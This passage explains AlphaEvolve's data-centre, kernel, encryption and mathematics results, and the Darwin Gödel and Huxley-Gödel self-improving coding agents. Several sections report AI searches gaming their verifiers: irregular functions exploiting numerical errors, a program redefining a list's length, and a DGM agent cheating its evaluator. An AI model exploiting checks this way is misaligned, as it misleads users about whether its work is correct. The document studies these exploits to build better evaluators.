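| Attention kernel for running a model | Code already optimised by a compiler | Kernel 32% faster; surrounding code 15% faster |
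| Arithmetic circuit in a chip | A highly optimised design | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure for power or area |

The scheduling task resembles FunSearch's bin packing. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, must fit each job's needs for both processors and memory. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can take no more jobs, so its memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines. If c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the evolved score is

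−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 2.5 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.1, and scores about −9. Borg ranks the first machine higher because the job would leave the second with 72 gigabytes of memory but only half a processor free.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. The rule could do only limited harm because it just ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. Google chose it over a neural network trained for the same task partly because it performed better and partly because engineers can read and debug a formula.

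The attention result concerns FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing how a model relates the words of a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, which engineers seldom touch by hand. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. This code ran an already trained model on graphics processors, so it did not speed up Gemini's training.

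For the chip circuit, AlphaEvolve modified a design written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Davis had doubted that the system had ever worked in any language but Python, but here it did. This is the weakest of the four results because tools used later in Google's design process independently found the same improvement, so the benefit was finding it earlier.

### How a 23% faster kernel saves 1% of training

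A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Gemini's training uses a matrix-multiplication kernel that cuts large matrices into tiles, because a chip can hold only part of a matrix in its fastest memory. The tiles must be small enough to fit in that memory, but making them too small wastes time moving data. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile sizes, and the evaluator timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes collected from real users, and the winning rule was tested on the other half.

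Suppose the kernel takes up a fraction f of training time and becomes s times as fast. The new training time, as a share of the old, is

(1 − f) + f/s,

so the saving is f(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23, the bracket is about 0.187. A total saving of 1% then means that f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. In a training run of 100 days, the kernel would have accounted for about 5.3 days. It now takes 4.3 days, and the run finishes a day earlier.

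This estimate assumes that "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, and that the kernel does not run at the same time as other work. If it means 23% less time, f is about 4.3%. Either way, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 4% to 5% of training time. Further savings have to come from other parts of the process, and ten successive reductions of 1% would cut training time by only 9.6%.

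A day saved on a very large training run can still be worth a lot of money. The search also saved engineering time. Novikov and colleagues write in the paper that days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, although in their announcement they say the work used to take weeks.

### What was recursive, and what was not

Gemini models proposed the tiling rules, and the best rule reduced the computing time needed to train Gemini models. In that sense, AlphaEvolve improved the process that produces its own mutation operator. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training.

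However, the loop did not make Gemini better at proposing edits. A tiling rule changes how the chip divides up a multiplication but not the mathematical operation itself, so the same training run should produce essentially the same model sooner. The model would improve only if people used the saved time for something useful, such as more training.

AlphaEvolve also did not choose Gemini's training data, architecture or training objective, and it did not run the training. People picked the kernel as a target, set up the timing tests and put the new rule into use. The image-classifier example shows that the method can edit a network's architecture when the user marks that code as open to change. Doing the same for Gemini would take far more compute, because each candidate architecture would need a training run to score it.

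In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. As a next step, they suggested training future models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, which would change the weights directly.

### Deployments in 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of Google's next TPUs. It had also found better rules for cache replacement, which decide what to discard when fast memory fills up, in two days instead of months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification, the amount of data physically written to storage for each unit a user asks to store, by 20%. Its ideas for compilers cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

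Customers reported much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, sped up the training and use of its molecular simulation models about fourfold. The update does not describe the starting code in either case. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had already tuned, so the larger gain does not show that the search itself had improved by as much.

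Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a search that ran for up to 24 hours on 100 TPUs, or at most 2,400 chip-hours. The search targeted two schemes, TFHE, which encrypts bits or small whole numbers, and CKKS, which encrypts lists of numbers. The baselines were libraries that experts had already tuned for TPUs.

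| Operation | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrap | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5 times |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31 times |
| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18 times |

Three changes account for most of the TFHE gain. The evolved code handles eight steps of a loop together, so it loads shared values less often. It also splits a large block of data in two, which lets the chip fetch one part while it computes with another. The biggest improvement came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers. The values ran only from 0 to 255, and their existing format could represent them well enough.

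The evaluator scored each program by the running time of the whole operation, since speeding up one part does not guarantee a faster whole. It rejected programs that gave wrong answers on encrypted test data or weakened the security settings. A programmer still reviewed the best code before adding it to the library, because tests on random inputs can miss a rare error. According to the paper, automatically checking that old and new code always behave alike is an unsolved research problem. People also wrote the prompts, which steered the search towards better use of the chip and away from new encryption algorithms.

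### What a cloud customer must supply

Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the models, the program database, the prompt builder, and the code that connects them. The customer designs and builds the evaluator.

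According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the customer writes a problem description of up to 5,000 characters and supplies a working program with at least one marked block of editable code. Google recommends no more than 50 files and about 5,000 lines in total. During a run, the customer's computer requests a candidate program, runs it, and sends back the scores with any comments that might help the model, such as a warning that the program slowed down on large inputs.

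AlphaEvolve always tries to raise the scores it is given, so a customer who wants a faster program must submit its running time as a negative number. Google Cloud advises against scores that only record a pass or a fail, because they don't change when a failing program comes closer to working. It also recommends at most five different scores.

| Setting | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per experiment | 100 | 100,000 |
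| Programs in progress at once | 1 | 30 |
| Length of experiment | 24 hours | 7 days |

A slow evaluator limits how many programs an experiment can test. If each test takes an hour and 30 run at once, the experiment can score at most 30 × 24 × 7 = 5,040 programs in a week, however fast the models write them.

Customers can add background material to every prompt, such as the exact mathematical statement of the problem and its constraints. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* warns that the quality of the edits falls once the prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Customers can also choose up to two models and set how often the service calls each one. Google changed the default three times between June and October 2026, ending with a Gemini 4 model. New experiments that used the default therefore got a newer mutation operator automatically, but the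 quality of the evaluator still depended on the customer.

The service does not write a first working program from a plain-language request. Google Cloud also advises against using it for standard problems such as linear programming, where existing methods find exact answers. For suitable problems, much of the work is discovering which constraints and scores to state, as Bäuerle and colleagues found with the mathematicians they studied.

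## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems: what people had to decide

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, reported how AlphaEvolve had performed on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Their paper describes every problem they tried, including the failures and those they attempted only briefly.

The problems came from the mathematical literature, and some already had known answers. Most are about finding the best possible value of some number, which suits AlphaEvolve, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on mathematics in general. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one simple inequality, repeated runs with a small model cost a few dollars and beat the published record.

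| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Constant in an autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 |
| Exponent comparing sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |

Other mathematicians soon beat the last of these records, raising the exponent to 1.1731 with methods closer to those behind the earlier figure. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach that nobody had taken the time to find. They consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

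### Searching for one object or for a general rule

For most problems, the group evolved the time-limited search programs described earlier, an approach it calls search mode. Each new program starts from the best construction found so far and tries to improve it. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to score well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments do better later. The final construction often comes from a chain of programs, so mathematicians can't explain it from any single one, but they can still check and study it.

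In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves one program that must work for every size of a problem, and the score is an average over many sizes. One example is the Kakeya problem in a finite space. For a prime number p, the space is a p × p × p grid in which arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every possible direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, one evolved program builds a Kakeya set of at most

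p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. The formula gives 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, and 697 of 2,197 for p = 13. The best earlier formula has the same first two terms, so the improvement is small.

The program scored well on the primes tested, but this could not prove that it works for all primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof. AlphaProof, a Google system for formal proofs, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

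A score averaged over particular sizes can also mislead. On a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve's sets of roughly 30,000 numbers did slightly better than a standard construction. After studying the program, the group concluded that the advantage came from the sets' modest size and would become negligible as the sets grew.

### A success: difference bases

A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6:

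1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1, 6 = 6 − 0.

Mathematicians want a small set that covers a long range. A set of k numbers has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so n cannot be larger than that, and the ratio k²/n is always above 2. The set above has a ratio of 16/6, or about 2.667. Mathematicians don't know how low the ratio can go, but before this work they knew that the limit lay between 2.434 and 2.6571. The upper figure came from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166 (128²/6,166 ≈ 2.6571).

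This problem converts almost directly into a score. A program outputs n and a set, and an evaluator can subtract every pair, check that no difference is missing, and compute the ratio. Any valid set with a lower ratio improves the upper bound.

On its own, AlphaEvolve did not beat 2.6571. The group then supplied the central idea by giving it working code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, for example, the differences between members of {0, 1, 3} include each number from 1 to 6 exactly once, so no pair is redundant. Starting from that code, AlphaEvolve found a better way to use the construction and reached 2.6390, closing about 8% of the gap between the two known limits.

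### A failure: balanced sequences

The Erdős discrepancy problem concerns sequences of plus and minus ones. Take every term of the sequence, then every second term, every third, and so on, and keep a running total for each selection. No total may stray further from zero than a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the longest possible sequence has 11 terms, such as

+ − − + − + + − − + +

This sequence can't be extended to a twelfth term. The first 11 terms add up to +1, so the twelfth would have to be negative, but terms 3, 6 and 9 add up to −1, so it would also have to be positive.

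With a limit of 2, the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, and Georgiev and colleagues tested how close AlphaEvolve could get to that length. The score was mainly the number of terms before the first violation. That number stays the same until a program gets one term further, so the group added a fraction that depended on how many totals the next term would push over the limit. In the example above, a twelfth minus breaks one of the six totals that include term 12, while a plus breaks three, so the minus comes closer to satisfying the limit.

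AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. In a new run, the group suggested that it try sequences that are roughly multiplicative, meaning that the sign at position 15, for example, is the product of the signs at positions 3 and 5. AlphaEvolve then reached 380 terms in the same time, still only a third of the maximum.

The hint may have held the search back as well as helped it, because no fully multiplicative sequence within this limit has more than 344 terms. The score probably held the search back too, because a sequence that stops at term 380 may need different signs near its beginning, and the score doesn't show which ones to change.

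### What hints changed

| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No better than 2.6571 | Code for a classical construction | 2.6390 | 2.6571 before this work |
| Balanced sequences (higher is better) | 200 | Try multiplicative sequences | 380 | 1,160 |
| Hardy–Littlewood constant (higher is better) | 1.5 | Ideas from a published construction | 1.533 | 1.5675 |
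| Points left out of a Nikodym set (higher is better) | About q log q | The size that was achievable | About q^1.5 | About q^1.5 |

The Nikodym result is the most surprising of these because the hint contained no method. Nikodym sets are related to Kakeya sets. Here they lie in a plane of q² points, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In AlphaEvolve's first attempts, the number left out grew like q log q. When the group told it that q^1.5 was possible, it immediately started finding sets with that growth rate and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000.

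Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. They also observed that it uses the user's advice as fully as it can while keeping the main idea. An expert's choice of advice therefore partly determines which solutions the search reaches. For several results, it is incomplete to say only that AlphaEvolve found them, because the same system did not find them without the hint.

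### Programs that exploited the verifier

In the first problem the group tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function with a high score on a certain integral, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score.

Any evaluator that checks a continuous condition at a finite number of points has this weakness. For example, cos(200πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.01 but −1 halfway between them, so an evaluator that checked only those multiples would accept it as a positive function.

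The most effective fix was to limit what a program could submit. On related problems, the group allowed only step functions, which are constant on intervals of fixed width. Integrals of this type are then linear between grid points, so an evaluator can compute their maximum and minimum exactly. Search mode with step functions improved the best known bound on several of these problems, and the group says it would use the same set-up if it returned to the first one.

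Exact arithmetic is another defence, but it takes longer. For one problem, the group compared a slow verifier that used exact fractions with a faster one that used rounded decimals and sometimes let errors through. For another, the group searched with a coarse set of test points and checked the finished constructions on a finer set.

Rounding also affects legitimate solutions. In the sphere-touching problem, the evaluator added up all the overlaps between spheres, and rounding errors meant the total was rarely exactly zero. The group accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, because a mathematical result then guarantees that a perfect arrangement exists nearby. For spherical designs, which are sets of points that represent a whole sphere evenly, it accepted errors below 10⁻⁸ and left the exact proof for later. Until that proof is done, those designs are very precise candidates for records.

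### Eleven mathematicians and their experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues found that exploits were also common in the work of users outside Google. Their 11 participants were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction and then three months to work on problems they chose. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks and studied their messages and experiment logs.

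The participants averaged about 210 experiments each and rarely ran only one on a given problem. One representative participant began with short runs, changed the set-up after each, and only later started runs of several days.

Many of the changes concerned the score. In one exchange, a participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found the easy answer and then stalled, because its whole-number score did not improve as it got closer to using one slice fewer. The participant asked about partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that a 99% solution can look very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while complete ones still scored higher.

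Other changes closed loopholes. One program created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. The interface included a short test run and an AI reviewer that looked for known types of exploit before an experiment began. These checks caught many common problems, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. One participant said that the system was often cheating when they "thought it was doing well."

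The participants published several papers from this work. However, the study did not compare the participants with mathematicians who lacked the tool, and the researchers had built the interface they were evaluating. Participants could also ask the developers for help and had no strict limits on computing. People who pay for each run may not be able to afford so many rounds of correction.

### Dividing the work between experts and the search

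People had several jobs in the two studies. One was to choose questions worth answering. The difference-basis problem came from a literature search based on Gemini 2.5, but the mathematicians decided which problems to run. Participants in the later study said that because experiments took little effort, they could test ideas they would otherwise have left alone.

People then have to choose a score that improves as a candidate gets closer to a solution. One problem asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. A count of touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

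The group then had to repair the measure, and not only to close loopholes. While looking for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, a statement about patterns in networks, the group knew that completely uniform networks always produce an exact tie. It penalized nearly uniform networks to keep the search from settling there. AlphaEvolve still found no counterexample.

Finally, people have to work out what the output means. In one case, the mathematicians thought they knew exactly which constants made an inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all other values, but the ones it found did not rule out a small extra region. By studying these polynomials, the mathematicians realised that they had overlooked a condition in the problem, that the roots must add up to zero. They turned the numerical evidence into two new conjectures, which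 another mathematician later proved. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, they simplified a complicated AlphaEvolve construction by hand and obtained a better one.

### Why constructions suit the search better than proofs

A search can improve a construction a little at a time, and a single valid example proves a bound. A list of 593 positions shows that at least 593 spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. A proof that 594 is impossible would have to rule out every arrangement of 594 spheres, and so far mathematicians have proved only that the number cannot exceed 868. The group had no way to use AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper limits of this kind.

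An unfinished proof also has no obvious score, as the FunSearch team had noted, because a proof missing one step may be nearly complete or hopeless. But some general limits follow from a single well-chosen function. Some upper limits on the density of packed spheres are of this type, and AlphaEvolve could search for the functions that establish them.

The continuous version of the Kakeya problem asks how little space thin tubes can fill if they point in every direction and may overlap. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found arrangements that filled less space than an earlier construction. But Georgiev and colleagues judged that it could not reproduce a recent theorem limiting how small the volume can be.

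In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and the key step was a new auxiliary differential equation.

OpenAI has disclosed only part of how its models reach such results. For an earlier release that month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* names an internal frontier model and says that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Only 78 were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs, which lie largely outside AlphaEvolve's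 range. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents for the company's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. These details don't show how the systems generated, compared and revised their attempts, so it is unclear how much their method has in common with an evolutionary loop.

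People still have to interpret the proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. People also have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the original problem, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, therefore recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

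## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold

AlphaEvolve edits programs for problems its users choose, but the system that does the editing stays as its engineers wrote it. In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which uses a similar loop to change the editing system itself. It starts with one coding agent, which rewrites its own scaffold to produce new agents. Over a two-week run, the best agent's score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, although the model inside it never changed.

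### Test scores in place of proofs

The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, subject only to the limits of computation.

According to Schmidhuber's essay *2006* (2007), the machine's software contains axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its code and any available information about its surroundings. It also contains a utility function, a formal measure of success such as expected total future reward. A proof searcher works through pairs, each containing a proof and a program that would rewrite the machine. Once it finds a proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine carries it out, even if this destroys the proof searcher. The proof must account for the time that the search and the rewrite take. He showed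 that such rewrites are optimal with respect to the utility function, within the limits of what the axioms can prove.

Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a real coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a seemingly useful tool that runs tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, so it may work well in one setup and confuse the agent in another.

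The DGM therefore makes the change first and then measures the new agent on a coding benchmark. This makes the idea practical but gives up the guarantee. The new agent may score well by luck or because the change suits those particular tasks. The search can also get stuck on a local optimum, so the DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents instead of building only on the latest one.

### One iteration

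Each agent is a repository of Python code wrapped around a foundation model. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views, creates or overwrites files. The file tool works only on whole files, so changing one line of a thousand-line file with it means writing out all thousand lines again.

The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. People have confirmed that the problems are solvable. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it has not seen.

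In each iteration, the system draws a parent from the archive. It gives OpenAI's o1 model the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the attempted solution, the hidden tests and their results. Following a fixed prompt, o1 proposes one improvement meant to help with any repository, not just the one in that task. It writes the proposal as a feature request, like those programmers post on GitHub.

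The parent treats this request as an ordinary programming task, except that it changes a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The system runs the child on ten benchmark tasks and discards it if it doesn't compile or can no longer edit code. Every other child enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. All of this happens in isolated environments with time limits, so a faulty agent can do little damage.

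Because o1 is shown the hidden tests, it could build the answers into its feature requests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, although one agent cheated its evaluator in a separate experiment on invented tool calls.

### Choosing a parent

The parent-selection rule favours agents that score well and have few children. If agent i solves a fraction α_i of its tasks and has n_i children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is

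p_i = s_i h_i / Σ_j s_j h_j,

where s_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) and h_i = 1 / (1 + n_i).

The sum runs over all agents in the archive that have not reached a perfect score. Suppose there are three.

| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | Weight s × h | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 35% |

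C has the best score, but B is the most likely parent because it has fewer children. If none of the three had children, their chances would be 6%, 33% and 61%.

For scores well below 0.5, s behaves almost exactly like the exponential rule in the packing example with a temperature of 0.1. Above 0.5, s levels off, so further gains in score make less difference to selection. Every agent always has a nonzero chance of being selected, so the search can return to an old design at any time.

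### Eighty iterations and their cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both edited the agents and solved the tasks.

Children that passed the ten-task check went on to 50 more tasks. Those that solved over 40% of the combined 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive then attempted another 140, for a total of 200.

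Running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 in model calls. Only 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code, and testing 41 agents at that price comes to about $14,000. The whole run cost about $22,000.

The DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. The sample is too small to distinguish the two scores. The DGM had matched a good human design, but some closed-source agents still scored higher.

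A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 exercises in six programming languages. Most exercises involve writing one file from scratch. The agents used o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, for these tasks, at a cost of about $5 per 60 tasks.

| Polyglot tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The first agent scored about the same on both sets, while the best agent's score fell by 7.3 points on the full one. Such a drop is common when a search picks its winner on a small number of tasks, because luck usually contributes to the winning score. The improvement does seem repeatable, since three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

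### What the agents built

One early agent replaced the command that overwrites a whole file with one that swaps a single piece of text for another. The new command works only if the old text appears exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error explaining the problem. Many later agents on SWE-bench descended from this one. The archive also held other attempts at finer editing, including one with separate modes for whole files, lines and short pieces of text. Performance varied widely between these versions, so it helped that the search could try the same idea more than once.

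Later changes affected how the agent worked through a task. One version made up to three attempts, starting again if its solution was empty or changed only the test files. Other changes had the agent produce several solutions and use a model to pick the best, or consider earlier attempts when making a new one. These features would be familiar to a software engineer, and the DGM's contribution was to arrive at them from failure logs, choose among versions, and combine them in a working agent.

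The best agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped that lineage.

### Removing self-improvement or the archive

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the DGM removed. In the version without self-improvement, the first agent made every edit, so improvements in later agents could not lead to better edits. In the version without open-ended exploration, the system kept only the latest agent that could still edit code. A third version, called greedy, kept the archive but always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

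| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Without self-improvement | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Without open-ended exploration | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Most of the gain came without self-improvement. When the first agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and the Polyglot score rose 14 points, compared with 24. Letting improved agents edit themselves added about 10 points on each benchmark. Self-editing may also explain why 51.3% of the full DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent did the editing.

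Even the 10 points are uncertain. The paper gives a single score for each reduced version, and the full DGM cost $22,000 to run, against about $10,000 each for the versions without self-improvement and without open-ended exploration. With the same budget, those versions could have run for longer. This might not have helped much, because Zhang and colleagues report that progress without self-improvement soon slowed.

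The 23.0% result exaggerates the archive's value because it comes from a weak baseline. That version always built on its latest working agent, so one bad edit held back everything that followed. The greedy version recovered much of the loss with a simple rule, and the DGM's less greedy choice of parents added about 10 points on SWE-bench.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the evolved agents in settings that the search had not used, because scaffolds that suited only one model or one set of tasks would be of little general use.

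| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

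The agent from the SWE-bench run transferred well. Its new scaffold improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance even more than that of the model used to build it. On Polyglot, the same agent came within two points of the agent evolved on that benchmark.

The agent from the Polyglot run, by contrast, lost nearly all of its advantage when given a stronger model, keeping a lead of about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues also cite these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but the gains are too small to support that. The Polyglot scaffold may mostly have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini.

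More encouragingly, the best agent from a separate run that used only Python exercises did almost as well in other languages as an agent that had evolved on all of them.

### Whether better coders make better self-improvers

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. The argument is that editing an agent's code is a programming task, so a better programmer should do it better. The extra 10 points from self-improvement fit that argument.

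However, deciding what to change is also part of self-improvement, and in the DGM the o1 model does this for the agents, with a prompt that never changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, identify this fixed step as a bottleneck. They also point out that the argument fails outside programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

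Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption within programming. For each agent in a finished search, they found the best score that any of its descendants reached, then measured how closely the agent's own score predicted it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot when agents that took more tests were given more weight, and 0.406 and 0.357 without the weighting.

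A good score is therefore a positive but weak sign that an agent will have good descendants. The measure is flawed because an agent with many descendants has more chances to produce an excellent one, and the search decides how many each agent gets. Even so, if benchmark scores reliably predicted self-improvement, the correlations should have been much higher.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

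The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by the test results of each agent's clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The concept is associated with Julian Huxley. HGM divides the total number of tests the clade's members have passed by the total number they have taken. In this example, both agents have two children.

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Own score | Clade score |
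|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10, 3 of 10 | 60% | 12/30 = 40% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10, 8 of 10 | 40% | 18/30 = 60% |

The DGM's rule would make A about 2.7 times as likely as B to become a parent. HGM favours B, whose children have improved on it.

It does not simply take the higher clade score, since a few tests can mislead. Instead, it draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

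Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution centres near the clade score and narrows as results accumulate. At the start of a run, τ is 1, and B would beat A in roughly 94% of draws. As the budget runs out, τ grows, the distributions narrow further, and the choice becomes greedier.

HGM also assigns one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing, while the DGM gives each new child a whole batch of tasks. HGM creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

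Wang and colleagues also proved that a search using an agent's true long-term promise, rather than an estimate, could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent's score matters. HGM uses only an estimate, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

The clade score predicted the best descendant with a correlation of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant to avoid a circular result. The clade score still had an advantage over an agent's own score, because it drew on results from other descendants.

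Three systems then started with the same agent and got 800 tests each. The third was SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025 that always edits its best version so far.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor time, SWE-bench | Polyglot | Processor time, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
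| HGM | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

HGM solved 34 SWE-bench tasks to the DGM's 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The time it saved is more convincing, although part of that comes from running edits and tests in parallel. The evidence that an agent's descendants predict its potential is therefore stronger than the evidence that using this prediction produces better final agents.

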